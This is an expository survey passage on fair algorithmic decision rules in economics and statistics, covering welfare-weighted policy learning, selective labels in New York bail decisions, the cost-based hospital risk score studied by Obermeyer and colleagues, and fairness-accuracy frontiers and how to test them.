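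Despite these difficulties, Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that the expected loss from using an estimated rule shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, as it does for the mean, if the candidate rules are not too complex. However, their upper limit on the loss is proportional to the largest weight in the welfare measure, which is 1 for the mean, 2 for Gini welfare and 5 for the more inequality-averse version. Fan and colleagues target the worst-off share, whose members depend on the rule, so they also have to estimate the income cutoff for that share along with the rule.

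*Locally Robust Policy Learning* (Terschuur, 2025) extends the doubly robust approach to Gini welfare by comparing people in pairs. The amount of computation rises quickly with sample size, since the 2,971 people in the application form about 4.4 million pairs. The application uses data from a long-running US survey to decide whether a child should attend preschool, with earnings between the ages of 25 and 35 as the outcome. Families chose whether to use preschool, so the estimates rely on family background variables, such as parental income and education, to rule out confounding.

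The rule with the highest average earnings sends 84% of the children to preschool. The Gini rule sends 87%, which lowers average earnings from $39,727 to $39,383 and the Gini index from 0.392 to 0.386. The additional children come from families with incomes between about $37,700 and $51,500, and their mothers had attended college but had no more than 16 years of education. Preschool appears to reduce these children's average earnings. Gini welfare never rises when a whole group gets poorer, so if the estimates are right, preschool must also raise some of the lower earnings within the group. A parent might still reject this trade-off, since no one knows in advance which children would gain.

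### Choosing the fairest rule that wastes nothing

Rank-dependent welfare can favor a rule that leaves one sex or ethnic group far behind, as long as the overall distribution improves. In *Fair Policy Targeting*, Viviano and Bradic (2020) account for groups directly. They consider only Pareto-optimal rules, where no other available rule would make one group better off without making the other worse off, and choose the least unfair of these. The policymaker can define unfairness as a gap in selection rates, a gap in benefits or something else. Limiting the choice to Pareto-optimal rules prevents closing a gap by helping nobody.

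The procedure uses the doubly robust estimator to calculate each group's average benefit from any rule. It then takes a series of weights *w* between 0 and 1 and finds the highest attainable value of

*w* × (benefit to group A) + (1 − *w*) × (benefit to group B)

for each weight. A rule stays in the running if it comes close enough to the maximum for at least one weight. The tolerance allows for sampling error and shrinks as the data grow. Finally, an optimization program searches the remaining rules for the least unfair one.

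Viviano and Bradic test this on an entrepreneurship program for North American undergraduates. The data cover 335 finalists, of whom about 27% were women and 53% took part. The outcome is whether a student was working in the startup after the program ended. The rule can select at most 150 students. In one version, it can use each student's major, years to graduation, years of entrepreneurship, school rank and startup region.

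| How the program chooses its rule | Women working in the startup | Men working in the startup |
|---|---|---|
| Highest overall rate, using gender | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| Highest overall rate, without using gender | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Highest overall rate, without using gender, if women benefit at least as much as men | 33.1% | 26.5% |
| Pareto-optimal rule with the smallest gap in selection rates | 43.3% | 20.8% |

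The third rule, which has a ban on using gender and a fairness constraint, is worse for both women and men than the first. This supports Viviano and Bradic's main objection to constraints, that they can hurt the people they are meant to protect. The objection has less force where the law forbids the use of gender. Their method can respect such a ban, but then it searches for Pareto-optimal rules only among those that ignore gender.

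The last rule raises the women's rate by 5.7 percentage points compared with the first and lowers the men's by 6.4. Because most finalists are men, the overall rate falls from about 30% to 27%, which is roughly 11 fewer students working in startups. The chosen rule implies a welfare weight, although Viviano and Bradic present it as an advantage that nobody has to choose one and defend it to the public. The implied weight on the women's average benefit is 0.924, so a gain to one woman counts about 34 times as much as the same gain to one man. Other weights might produce the same rule in such a small sample, so 34 is only a rough guide, but a policymaker who would reject any ratio close to it should not adopt the rule. Among the rules where neither group can gain without the other losing, the method picks the fairest, however much one group loses.

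The sample also limits what the comparison can show. With only about 89 women, even a simple percentage would have a sampling error of around five points. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that limited data can shift errors toward one group, so that a rule in effect uses different welfare weights from those the policymaker chose. It recommends collecting data more evenly across groups when they differ greatly.

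*Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) extends the method to environmental policy, where an intervention in one place can affect people elsewhere.

### Equal treatment, equal benefit and the worst-off group

Frauen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fairness that a rule learned from past decisions might satisfy. Action fairness requires decisions to be independent of a sensitive attribute such as gender. Value fairness concerns how much each group benefits, and can mean either a small gap between groups or the best possible result for the worst-off group (maximin). To achieve action fairness, they train a neural network to produce a summary of each person's features that helps predict the outcome but keeps a second network from predicting the sensitive attribute. They then choose the best rule that uses only this summary.

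In their simulated lending data, the two kinds of fairness diverge widely. With no fairness requirement, the best rule gives the two groups average benefits of 0.74 and 1.46. Action fairness changes these to 0.02 and 1.43, so equal treatment removes almost all the worse-off group's benefit. Adding maximin brings both groups to 0.73, which restores almost all the benefit the worse-off group lost, but neither group does better than with no fairness requirement. Frauen and colleagues prove that maximin adds nothing when a rule can treat the groups separately, because the best rule overall is then also the best for each group. The proof assumes that the groups don't share a limit on places or money, since under such a limit helping one group can mean giving less to another.

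The effects were much smaller in data from a 2008 experiment that offered public health insurance to low-income adults in Oregon. Action fairness by gender lowered the estimated value of the rule from 0.137 to 0.130. Adding maximin raised the benefit to men, the worse-off group, from 0.093 to 0.100, but the results varied by about 0.01 between runs. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) treats welfare, fair actions and fair outcomes as three separate goals and works out when a rule can satisfy both kinds of fairness. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) adjusts the features a rule may use before fitting a decision tree, which leaves the estimates of each decision's value unchanged.

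Maximin can reduce a decision-maker's utility much less than equality does. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis et al., 2026) compares the two using German credit records and separate lending policies for each group. Under maximin, the lender could keep about 98% of its maximum utility, but closing the gap in benefits completely left it with less than 75%. Equality can require making the better-off group worse off even when this helps nobody else, whereas maximin never requires this.

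Alpha-fairness covers the range between maximizing total utility and maximin. If *u*ᵢ is a person's utility, which must be positive, the objective is

*W* = Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−*α*) / (1 − *α*),

or the sum of log *u*ᵢ when *α* is 1. At *α* = 0 it is simply total utility, and as *α* grows it approaches maximin. Suppose a program has one place left. It could raise one applicant's utility from 1 to 1.5 or another's from 2 to 2.8. Total utility favors the second applicant, whose gain is larger, while *α* = 1 favors the first, who gains 50% rather than 40%. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, ask whether this objective leads to equal selection rates across groups. In their model, members of a protected group start with lower utility, so a higher *α* selects more of them. The two groups' rates are equal only at a particular *α*, if at all, and a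 planner who cares more about the worse off should go beyond equality. But if selection would harm a third of the protected group, for example through mortgages they cannot repay, the group's selection rate never rises above two thirds, however large *α* is.

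## Bail in New York City: scoring a rule when outcomes are missing

The job training experiment recorded later earnings for everyone, whether or not they were offered training. Bail records have selective labels, meaning they show whether defendants came back to court only for those whom judges released. The missing outcomes are a problem when a new rule would release someone the judge jailed. If the rule would instead jail someone the judge released, analysts can look up whether that person missed court.

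In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues built their study of New York City judges around this difference. The data cover 758,027 people who were arrested between 2008 and 2013 and came before a judge for a release decision. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers trained a model to predict that risk. The model adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs include the current charge, criminal record, past failures to appear and age, but not race. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

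Judges and the model often disagreed. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model rated in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then missed court. A judge who thinks jail does great harm might knowingly release such people, so this doesn't prove that the judges made a mistake.

### Lenient and strict judges

If strict and lenient judges both rank defendants by risk, the additional people a strict judge jails should be the riskiest of those a lenient judge would release. The researchers could test this because judges were assigned mainly by who was working when a case came up. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants on average. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. Compared with that group, the release rate was 6.6 percentage points lower for the next fifth and 22.3 points lower for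 the strictest fifth.

The researchers took the people whom the most lenient judges had released and simulated jailing some of them, starting with those at the highest predicted risk. They knew every outcome because all of these people had gone free. They then compared the results with those of stricter judges.

| Who picks the additional detainees | Increase in share jailed (percentage points) | Reduction in missed court dates |
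|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth of judges | 6.6 | 9.9% |
| Model, jailing as many | 6.6 | 20.1% |
| Model, preventing as many missed dates | 2.8 | 9.9% |
| All four stricter fifths, on average | 13.0 | 18.7% |
| Model, jailing as many | 13.0 | 32.9% |
| Model, preventing as many missed dates | 6.3 | 18.7% |

The second most lenient judges could have found all their additional detainees among the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only a third came from there.

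The comparison would be biased in the model's favor if the most lenient judges were unusually good at using information missing from the records, such as a defendant's manner. The people they released would then be safer than their records suggest, and some of the model's apparent advantage would come from the judges' skill. To check, the researchers trained a model only on people released by the most lenient judges and used it to predict outcomes for people released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had special skill, the predicted risks should have been too low, but they were about right. This is reassuring, but stricter judges may also use unrecorded information, and because they release fewer people, those they release could be safer too. The two errors could then cancel out and hide the lenient judges' skill.

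A further test suggests that such information does more harm than good. The researchers trained another model to predict from a person's record whether judges would jail them, without showing it who missed court. Jailing the people with the highest predicted chance of being jailed, until the release rate matched the second group's, reduced missed court dates by 13.4%, compared with the 9.9% those judges achieved. Judges' decisions seem to have become worse on average when they departed from their usual treatment of similar records.

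Later work suggests that judges differ widely. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. A minority of judges may therefore know something useful that the records leave out.

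### Releasing people whom judges jailed

A rule that replaced the judges' ranking altogether would also release some of the people they jailed. To estimate the result, Kleinberg and colleagues gave each jailed defendant the outcome rate of released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, a rule that released as many people as the judges did would reduce missed court dates by 24.7%, or a court could keep the number of missed dates the same and lower the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4%. In data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large US counties, the same method gave an estimated reduction of 18.8% in missed court dates and rearrests combined.

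The assumption may be wrong, so the researchers also tried a much harsher one, that the most lenient judges detained perfectly and everyone they would jail would have missed court if released. Under this assumption the rule kept 58.3% of its reduction in missed dates and 44.2% of its reduction in jailing, leaving reductions of roughly 14% and 19%. Much of the benefit remains because it comes mostly from jailing high-risk people whom judges released and whose outcomes are on record.

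*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes how a judge may set an amount of bail that a defendant must pay to go free. Some people therefore stay in jail because they are poor, and a judge who seems to misjudge risk may have misjudged what a defendant could afford. But that can't explain all the mistakes, because among defendants whom judges released without asking for money, the riskiest 1% missed court 59.2% of the time.

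The effect on racial disparity depends on how the court uses the scores. Black and Hispanic defendants made up about 82% of all defendants and 88.9% of those whom judges jailed. Jailing the same number of people by predicted risk alone would raise their share of those jailed to 90.1%. The researchers then ranked each group separately and capped the number of black and Hispanic defendants jailed at the judges' number for each group. This kept almost all of the reduction in missed court dates. They also tried limiting each minority's share of the jail population to its share of all defendants, which would lower the combined share to about 82%. Missed court dates were still less common than under the judges.

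In Broward County, by contrast, equal detention rates raised violent crime by an estimated 9%. But that estimate was relative to the best single threshold, while the New York comparison is with judges, who rank defendants much less accurately than the model. A court that switches from a poor ranking to a good one can use part of the improvement to narrow a racial gap and still do better than it did before. To narrow the gap, it would have to treat defendants differently by race, which raises the same constitutional doubts as the separate thresholds in Broward County.

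### What the measured outcome leaves out

The model is designed only to prevent missed court dates, but judges may have other goals too. The model could then outperform judges on missed court dates by doing worse on those other goals. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias, and they chose to study bail partly because the law limits what a judge may consider. They would not draw the same conclusion about sentencing, where remorse, deterrence and retribution also matter but nobody records them.

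Violence is the most obvious omission, since judges might knowingly release people who are likely to miss court in order to keep dangerous people in jail. But the two risks go together. Of the people most likely to miss court, 4.8% were rearrested for murder, rape or robbery, compared with 1.9% of all released defendants. A rule that ranked people only by their risk of missing court would still reduce rearrests for those three crimes by 13.3%. A model trained to predict those crimes instead would reduce them by 57.3%, and would also do better than the judges on missed court dates.

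Judges may also want to spare people who have jobs or families, whatever their risk. The New York data don't record either, so the researchers turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia that gave eight of 16 judges guidelines based on statistical predictions of risk. Those judges made the recommended decision much more often than the other eight. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already pursuing their own aims well would have ignored the guidelines. This evidence is suggestive, but judges might also follow official guidelines out of deference or because disagreeing takes effort. The researchers say that more data would help.

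### What the records show without assumptions

Every method for filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify, as *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out. An analyst can avoid these assumptions by reporting the full range of results consistent with the records. Suppose a court released 70 of 100 defendants and jailed the other 30, and 14 of those released reoffended. A new rule would release the same 70 and 10 of the 30 who were jailed. The failure rate among released defendants would then be between 17.5% (14/80), if none of the additional ten reoffended, and 30% (24/80), if all of them did.

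The true rate could be anywhere in that range. The range is 12.5 points wide because outcomes are missing for 12.5% of the people released under the new rule, so a larger sample with the same proportions would not narrow it.

Error rates are even harder to determine, which is a serious problem for comparing them across groups. Suppose the analyst wants to know what share of all would-be reoffenders the new rule keeps in jail. The rule jails 20 people, none of whom has a recorded outcome. If none of them would reoffend, the share is zero. If all 20 would reoffend and none of the ten newly released people would, the share is 20/34, or 59%. Two groups could both have ranges this wide, and the data would not show which group the rule serves better.

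### Assumptions that narrow the range

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, offer a middle course between guessing one number and accepting the full range. They write the risk of people with recorded features *x* as

*μ*(*x*) = *μ*₁(*x*) + *π*₀(*x*) × *δ*(*x*).

Here *μ*₁ is the rate of reoffending among released people with those features, and *π*₀ is the share of such people whom judges jailed. *δ* is how much the jailed people's rate would have differed from *μ*₁ if they had been released. The analyst can get every term except *δ* from the records, so the analyst sets limits on *δ* and works out what those limits imply.

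In the example, suppose all 100 defendants have the same recorded features, so the rule can only pick its ten at random from those in jail. The released defendants reoffended at a rate of 20%. If the analyst assumes that the jailed defendants are at least as likely to reoffend, but no more than twice as likely, then an average of two to four of the ten would reoffend, and the rule's failure rate would be between 20% and 22.5%. If the analyst instead assumes that the two groups are equally likely to reoffend, the failure rate would be exactly 20%.

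Comparing judges can also give the limits. Suppose a more lenient judge saw 100 similar defendants and released 90, of whom 20 reoffended. If that judge had released everyone, between 20 and 30 would have reoffended. If defendants are randomly assigned to judges and there are enough cases, the same range applies to the first court's defendants. Fourteen of the defendants that court released reoffended, so between 6 and 16 of the 30 it jailed would have reoffended if released. A random ten of those 30 would include between 2 and 5.3 reoffenders on average, which gives a failure rate between 20% and about 24%.

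This calculation requires no assumption about how risky jailed people are, but it works well only if some judges jail very few people. According to Rambachan and colleagues, earlier studies that used judge assignment, including the New York one, reported a single figure from such a range. In some settings, an analyst can use a related outcome that is always recorded. For example, a bank can see whether people it refused a mortgage later defaulted on a credit card.

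Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 applications for personal loans at a large Australian bank. About a third led to a loan, and the bank could observe defaults only on those. They compared a standard credit score with one that allowed for the possibility that people without a loan were up to twice as likely to default as similar borrowers. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching between the two scores would change the decision for 10.1% of all applicants.

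They also tested whether the score would still be less accurate for poorer applicants once people without loans were included. Among people who got loans, the score's average squared error (its Brier score) was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for those above. The two groups' ranges of possible error began to overlap only when the researchers allowed applicants without loans to be 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. Someone who thinks the true ratio is well below that can conclude that the score is less accurate for poorer applicants. Among borrowers, the score ranked people within each income group almost equally well.

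Rambachan and colleagues work out which rule has the best worst-case result when a court knows only a range for a defendant's risk. If the court's utility counts only what released people do, the rule uses the top of the range. If all four combinations of decision and outcome matter equally, it uses the midpoint. If the utility counts only the effects of detention, the worst case is jailing someone harmless, so the rule uses the bottom of the range, and caution about missing data favors release.

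### The whole trade-off with missing outcomes

The methods so far evaluate one rule at a time. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Yiqi Liu, Francesca Molinari and Amilcar Velez study the whole fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of results that no other rule can beat on both groups' errors and the gap between them at once. They first assume nothing about how judges chose whom to release. To make the problem manageable, they measure accuracy by each group's share of wrong decisions and unfairness by the difference in selection rates. Missing outcomes then affect only the two error rates.

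Each possible pattern of missing outcomes gives a different frontier, but checking an existing rule against one pattern is enough. The analyst fills in the missing outcomes so that the existing rule is always right, assuming that the people it would detain would have reoffended and the people it would release would not have. An alternative rule is then wrong about every person with a missing outcome on whom the two rules disagree. Any other pattern can only help the alternative relative to the existing rule, so if the alternative scores higher under this pattern, it scores higher under all of them.

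In the earlier example, suppose the existing rule would detain all 100 defendants, who have the same recorded features, and an alternative would release them all. Of the 70 whom judges actually released, 56 did not reoffend, so the alternative corrects 56 mistakes and makes 14 new ones. Even if all 30 defendants with missing outcomes would have reoffended, the alternative would still make 56 − 14 − 30 = 12 fewer mistakes. But if judges had released only 50 defendants and 10 had reoffended, the same calculation would give 40 − 10 − 50 = −20, and an improvement could not be guaranteed from the records.

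For a whole population, the alternative must reduce mistakes in both groups without widening the selection gap. If the existing rule is off the frontier under every pattern, Liu, Molinari and Velez show how to construct one alternative that meets both conditions under every pattern. Among all rules with no larger selection gap, their rule guarantees the largest reduction in error for whichever group gains less. It also does not use group membership as an input, which matters where the law forbids doing so. If the test finds no such alternative, the existing rule could be on the frontier under some pattern, but the records are not enough to determine whether it is.

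The guarantee weights a needless detention and a missed reoffender equally, which few courts would accept. The existing rule must also be a fixed rule based on recorded features, so the test cannot evaluate the judges' own decisions. The method also excludes sets of features for which judges released nobody, or for which everyone they released had the same outcome. The researchers can map all the results that might be on the frontier, but two points on that map may require different assumptions about the same people's missing outcomes, so a court cannot treat the distance between them as a real trade-off.

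If outcomes are missing at random, meaning that jailed and released people with the same recorded features would have behaved alike, there is a single frontier. Liu, Molinari and Velez can then estimate it for any measure of loss, so a court could weight the two kinds of mistake differently. They use inverse weighting with a doubly robust correction, and they provide a statistical test of whether another rule is fairer or more accurate for at least one group, without being worse in any of these respects.

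The assumption holds if a court releases people by lottery, with odds that depend only on their records. It fails if judges learn something useful from interviews or documents that aren't in the data. The New York evidence gives the assumption some support, because if judges' departures from the record are mostly noise, release is close to random among people with the same record. The method also requires that everyone had some chance of release, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some defendants may not be eligible for bail.

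The draft of October 14, 2026 contains no results from real data. The software and the empirical applications were still in preparation, as was a statistical test for the case with no restriction on how judges chose.

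## A hospital care programme: the frontier between fairness and accuracy

State law specified which outcome New York's judges should consider, but a hospital that wants to find its sickest patients has to decide for itself how to measure sickness. That choice can affect fairness more than any threshold or penalty.

### Predicting cost instead of need

A large US academic hospital ran a program that gave extra attention to patients with complex health needs. A commercial algorithm scored patients by the likely cost of their care over the next year, and the program automatically enrolled the top 3%. Cost seems a reasonable stand-in for need, since sick people use more care and insurers record what everyone's care costs.

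In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' health. Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs, so the algorithm was calibrated for cost, its stated target, in both groups. But it was badly miscalibrated for health. At the score where automatic enrollment began, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had less access to care.

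The researchers simulated reassigning places from healthier White patients just above the threshold to sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. This raised the share of automatically enrolled patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained models on the same inputs to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. Neither model had a fairness term or separate thresholds. They then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a score that combined predictions of cost and health. In national data, Black patients were still sicker than White patients with the same score, but the gap was 84% smaller than with the original algorithm.

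An employer who has only biased performance reviews must guess how large the bias is. The hospital was better placed because its records also contained diagnoses and test results. Even so, a count of known illnesses can understate need in the group with less access to care, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has recorded.

### Errors, gaps and the frontier

Choosing a better outcome helped Black patients a great deal, but the hospital still wouldn't know how much further it could go, or what it would lose by doing so. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how to map all the results that a given set of inputs allows. They describe each rule by its average loss in each of two groups, and call these averages group errors. If every wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, a group's error is the share of its members whom the rule gets wrong.

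One rule dominates another if its error is no higher for either group, the gap between the two groups' errors is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is strictly smaller. The results of the undominated rules make up the fairness-accuracy frontier.

For example, an accurate rule might have errors of 0.10 for group A and 0.30 for group B, while an even rule has errors of 0.20 and 0.32. The even rule is worse for both groups, but it shrinks the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.12, so neither rule dominates the other. The even rule raises the average error by 0.06 and reduces the gap by 0.08, so a judge who minimises the average error plus λ times the gap would prefer it if λ is above 0.75.

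The frontier covers many views about fairness. Liang and colleagues prove that it consists of exactly those results that are best for somebody with the objective

−*w*(A) × *e*(A) − *w*(B) × *e*(B) − λ × |*e*(A) − *e*(B)|,

where *e* is a group's error, both weights *w* are positive, and λ is zero or more. Maximin, which tries to make the larger error as small as possible, is the case where all three weights are equal, because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference. A maximin judge would reject the even rule, since it raises the larger error from 0.30 to 0.32. Concern for the worse-off group is therefore no reason to choose the even rule. Only a concern about the gap itself could be.

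A hypothetical hospital shows how the frontier is built. It has 100 patients in each group and knows only how often each patient saw a doctor last year.

| Doctor visits | Group A: patients (in need) | Group B: patients (in need) |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 60 (3) | 50 (10) |
| Some | 20 (8) | 20 (12) |
| Many | 20 (18) | 30 (18) |

The rule that makes the fewest errors for group A enrolls only patients with many visits. It misses 11 of A's patients in need and enrolls two who are not in need, for 13 errors. Group B has the fewest errors if the hospital also enrolls patients with some visits, because most of B's patients in that row are in need. The next table shows the frontier from A's best rule to the fairest one.

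| Whom the hospital enrolls | Errors in A | Errors in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many visits (best for A) | 13 | 34 | 21 |
| Some or many visits (best for B) | 17 | 30 | 13 |
| Some visits only | 33 | 36 | 3 |
| Some visits, and a random eighth of those with few (fairest) | 39.75 | 39.75 | 0 |

The hospital can also reach any point between two neighboring rows by choosing at random which of the two rules to apply to each patient. Because the hospital can mix rules this way, the set of attainable error pairs, which Liang and colleagues call the feasible set, has no dents or holes. The frontier is the part of the set's edge that connects the best point for each group and the fairest point.

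Moving from A's best rule to B's best rule helps B at A's expense. Any further step towards fairness harms both groups. The first such step is to turn away patients with many visits, which adds 16 errors in A and six in B. It comes first because it narrows the gap more per error added in B than any other change. It raises the average error by 11 points and narrows the gap by 10, so only a judge with λ above 1.1 would take it. The last step requires λ above 1.75. At the fairest point, the hospital turns away the patients most likely to need help and enrolls others who are probably healthy.

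### When harming both groups can be justified

Whether anyone could reasonably accept a rule that is worse for both groups depends on whether the inputs are group-skewed or group-balanced. Inputs are group-skewed if one group has the higher error even under the rule that is best for it. The invented hospital's inputs are group-skewed, since B's best rule still makes 30 errors in B and 17 in A. Inputs are group-balanced if each group does at least as well as the other under its own best rule.

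Liang and colleagues prove that a rule that is worse for both groups can be on the frontier only if the inputs are group-skewed, because with balanced inputs a mixture of rules always does better. Suppose the rule that is best for group B has errors of 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B. Applying it to a random half of the patients, and the accurate rule to the rest, gives errors of 0.20 for A and 0.25 for B. This mixture has the same error for A as the even rule, a lower error for B, and a gap of only 0.05 between the groups.

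The same approach beats the even rule for any balanced inputs. Starting from the accurate rule, mixing in more of B's best rule lowers B's error and eventually eliminates the gap. If the gap closes before A's error reaches 0.20, both groups have errors below 0.20. If A's error reaches 0.20 first, B's error is at most 0.30, so the gap is at most 0.10.

When the inputs are skewed, mixing the two rules may not close the gap. If B's best rule has errors of 0.12 and 0.29, no mixture of it with the accurate rule can bring the gap below 0.17. To narrow it further, the hospital would have to make decisions that are worse for both groups.

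The theorem shows when a preference for equality could lead someone to choose the even rule, but not that anyone should have that preference. In an experiment on dividing payoffs cited by Liang and colleagues, 31% of participants had preferences that could lead them to choose a more equal division that left everyone worse off. Inputs are often skewed because the records reveal less about one group, as when medical costs predict need less well for Black patients than for White patients. A hospital can usually collect better information about that group instead, which could reduce the error for that group, and the gap between groups, without harming anybody.

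### The frontier in patient records

Liang and colleagues estimated frontiers for two medical datasets. One contains the 48,784 synthetic patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues released, which were designed to imitate the confidential originals. The task was to predict which patients would have more than six active chronic illnesses the following year, based on demographics other than race, past illnesses, costs, medications and test results. The table shows the estimated share of wrong predictions.

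| Rule | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Best for Black patients | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| Best for White patients | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Select nobody | 6% | 2% |

Black patients have the higher error even under the rule that is most accurate for them, so the inputs are group-skewed. A statistical test supported this. When the researchers considered only linear rules, which add up weighted inputs and apply a threshold, the best rules for the two groups were nearly the same. Almost the whole frontier then consisted of rules that narrow the gap in error between the groups by making more mistakes in both.

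The last row of the table shows that high need was about three times as common among Black patients as among White patients, because a rule that selects nobody errs only by missing sick patients. Any rule has more chances to be wrong in a group with more sick people. Equal error would mean getting at least 4.2% of White patients wrong, about twice the share the hospital would get wrong by selecting none of them. The measure also counts a missed patient and a needless enrollment as equally bad. These results therefore do not show that fair treatment of Black patients requires worse medicine. The framework allows other measures, such as the share of sick patients missed, but the analyst has to check for skew again under each one.

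The other dataset covers 101,766 hospital stays by patients with diabetes. The task was to predict whether patients would return to hospital, and the groups were women and men. The best rule for women and the best rule for men each had an error of about 39% for both groups, so there was almost no conflict between accuracy and fairness. The predictions were much less accurate than in the first dataset.

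The researchers also tried separate rules for each group. With these, a hospital can raise one group's error without changing the other's, so the worse-off group can always have its lowest possible error. In the invented hospital, separate rules could achieve 13 errors in A and 30 in B, or 30 in each, compared with nearly 40 in each under a single rule. In the two real datasets, though, separate rules did little for a judge who cares only about total accuracy, and nothing for one who cares only about the gap, since a single rule could already close it. They helped judges who care about both. This is awkward for the debate over race in medical algorithms, where supporters of using race usually appeal to total accuracy and opponents to equality.

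### Regulating the inputs instead of the rule

A hospital or bank often chooses its own decision rule, and may care only about accuracy. The regulator cannot choose the rule but can control what information the institution uses. Governments have barred employers from asking about criminal records, for example. In 1997 administrators at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the law school its applicants' test scores only as ranges, to try to influence admissions.

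Liang and colleagues prove that, by limiting the hospital's information, a regulator can bring about any attainable error pair that the hospital prefers to deciding with no information. The regulator can reduce each patient's file to a recommendation, "enroll" or "do not enroll", and the hospital will follow it as long as doing so is better than ignoring it. The regulator can reach the entire frontier this way in the diabetes data, but not in the Obermeyer data. Most patients in the Obermeyer data are White, and at the fairest point the hospital would make more mistakes overall than if it enrolled nobody, so it would ignore the recommendations.

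As with college admissions, a regulator in this position may want to ban an input. Suppose half of each group is in need, and a medical test is always right for group A but right only 60% of the time for group B. Without the test, the hospital can only guess, and the error rate is 0.5 for both groups. With it, the error rate is 0 for group A and 0.4 for group B. A regulator who wants to minimise the average error plus λ times the gap between the groups would ban the test if λ is above 0.75.

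The ban is no longer best if the regulator can use group identity. It can then add noise to A's test results, so that they too are right only 60% of the time, and pass B's results on unchanged. Both errors are now 0.4, which is better for everyone than the ban. More generally, Liang and colleagues show that when group identity is available, no regulator should completely ban another input that would change some decisions in each group. And if the inputs are group-balanced, with each group strictly better off than the other under its own best rule, banning group identity itself makes every regulator worse off. (Both results assume that the hospital would rather follow each group's best rule than decide with no information.)

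These results are a stronger argument against bans than for the alternative of adding noise to A's results. Compared with giving the hospital the full test, adding noise makes A's care worse and does nothing for B. A regulator would want to add noise only if it puts more weight on the gap than on A's error. Adding noise would also raise the same legal doubts as separate thresholds, because the whole procedure would depend on group identity even if the hospital's algorithm never received it.

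Where the law forbids using group identity, there is again a case for a ban. Liang and colleagues point out that colleges that may no longer consider race could have a reason to drop test scores altogether if they care enough about fairness.

### Testing whether a rule can be improved

The frontier describes what is possible with perfect knowledge of the population, but an investigator who suspects that a hospital's algorithm is needlessly unfair has only a sample of patients. If the investigator searches that sample for a better rule, the rule that does best will look better than it is, because the search favors rules that happened to suit those patients.

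Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, propose a test that avoids this problem. It starts from the assumption that no permitted rule is more accurate for both groups and also fairer than the existing one. The investigator then does the following:

1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Search one part for a rule that seems to improve on the existing one, using any method.
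3. Check on the other part whether the new rule is more accurate for each group and has a smaller gap.
4. Repeat with new random splits, and take the median of the resulting *p*-values.

A *p*-value is the probability of getting evidence at least this strong if there were no real improvement. In step 3, the investigator runs three separate tests and uses the largest *p*-value, so the new rule must pass all three. To estimate how much each result could vary by chance, the researchers use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the patients in the data and recalculates the result.

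The investigator can claim an improvement at the usual 5% level only if the median *p*-value is below 2.5%, a stricter limit that makes up for combining the splits. If there is no improvement, then on average across datasets, at most 2.5% of splits will produce a *p*-value below 2.5%. The median is below 2.5% only when at least half of the splits produce such a *p*-value. This can happen in at most 5% of datasets, because otherwise the average share of such splits would be above 2.5%.

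Repeating the split also makes cheating harder. An investigator who wants to find discrimination could secretly try many splits and report the one that shows it most strongly. With 20 independent attempts at a single-split test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If each attempt instead uses the median *p*-value from seven splits, the chance falls to about 0.03%. Auerbach and colleagues prove that seven splits are enough to make the test more resistant to manipulation when the *p*-values are independent. In practice the *p*-values are correlated because the splits reuse the same patients, and the proof then shows only that some larger number of splits is enough. Repeated splitting also can't stop an investigator from trying several definitions of fairness and reporting the most favorable result, so everyone needs to agree on the definitions beforehand.

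The investigator can ask for improvements of a particular size, such as a gap at least 20% smaller with no loss of accuracy for either group. US disparate-impact cases can depend on whether such an alternative exists, and some courts also consider whether the difference is large enough to matter. Accuracy and fairness can have different measures. For example, a bank could measure accuracy by profit and fairness by the rate at which it wrongly refuses loans. The investigator can also restrict the search to rules that stay within a practical limit, such as a fixed number of places.

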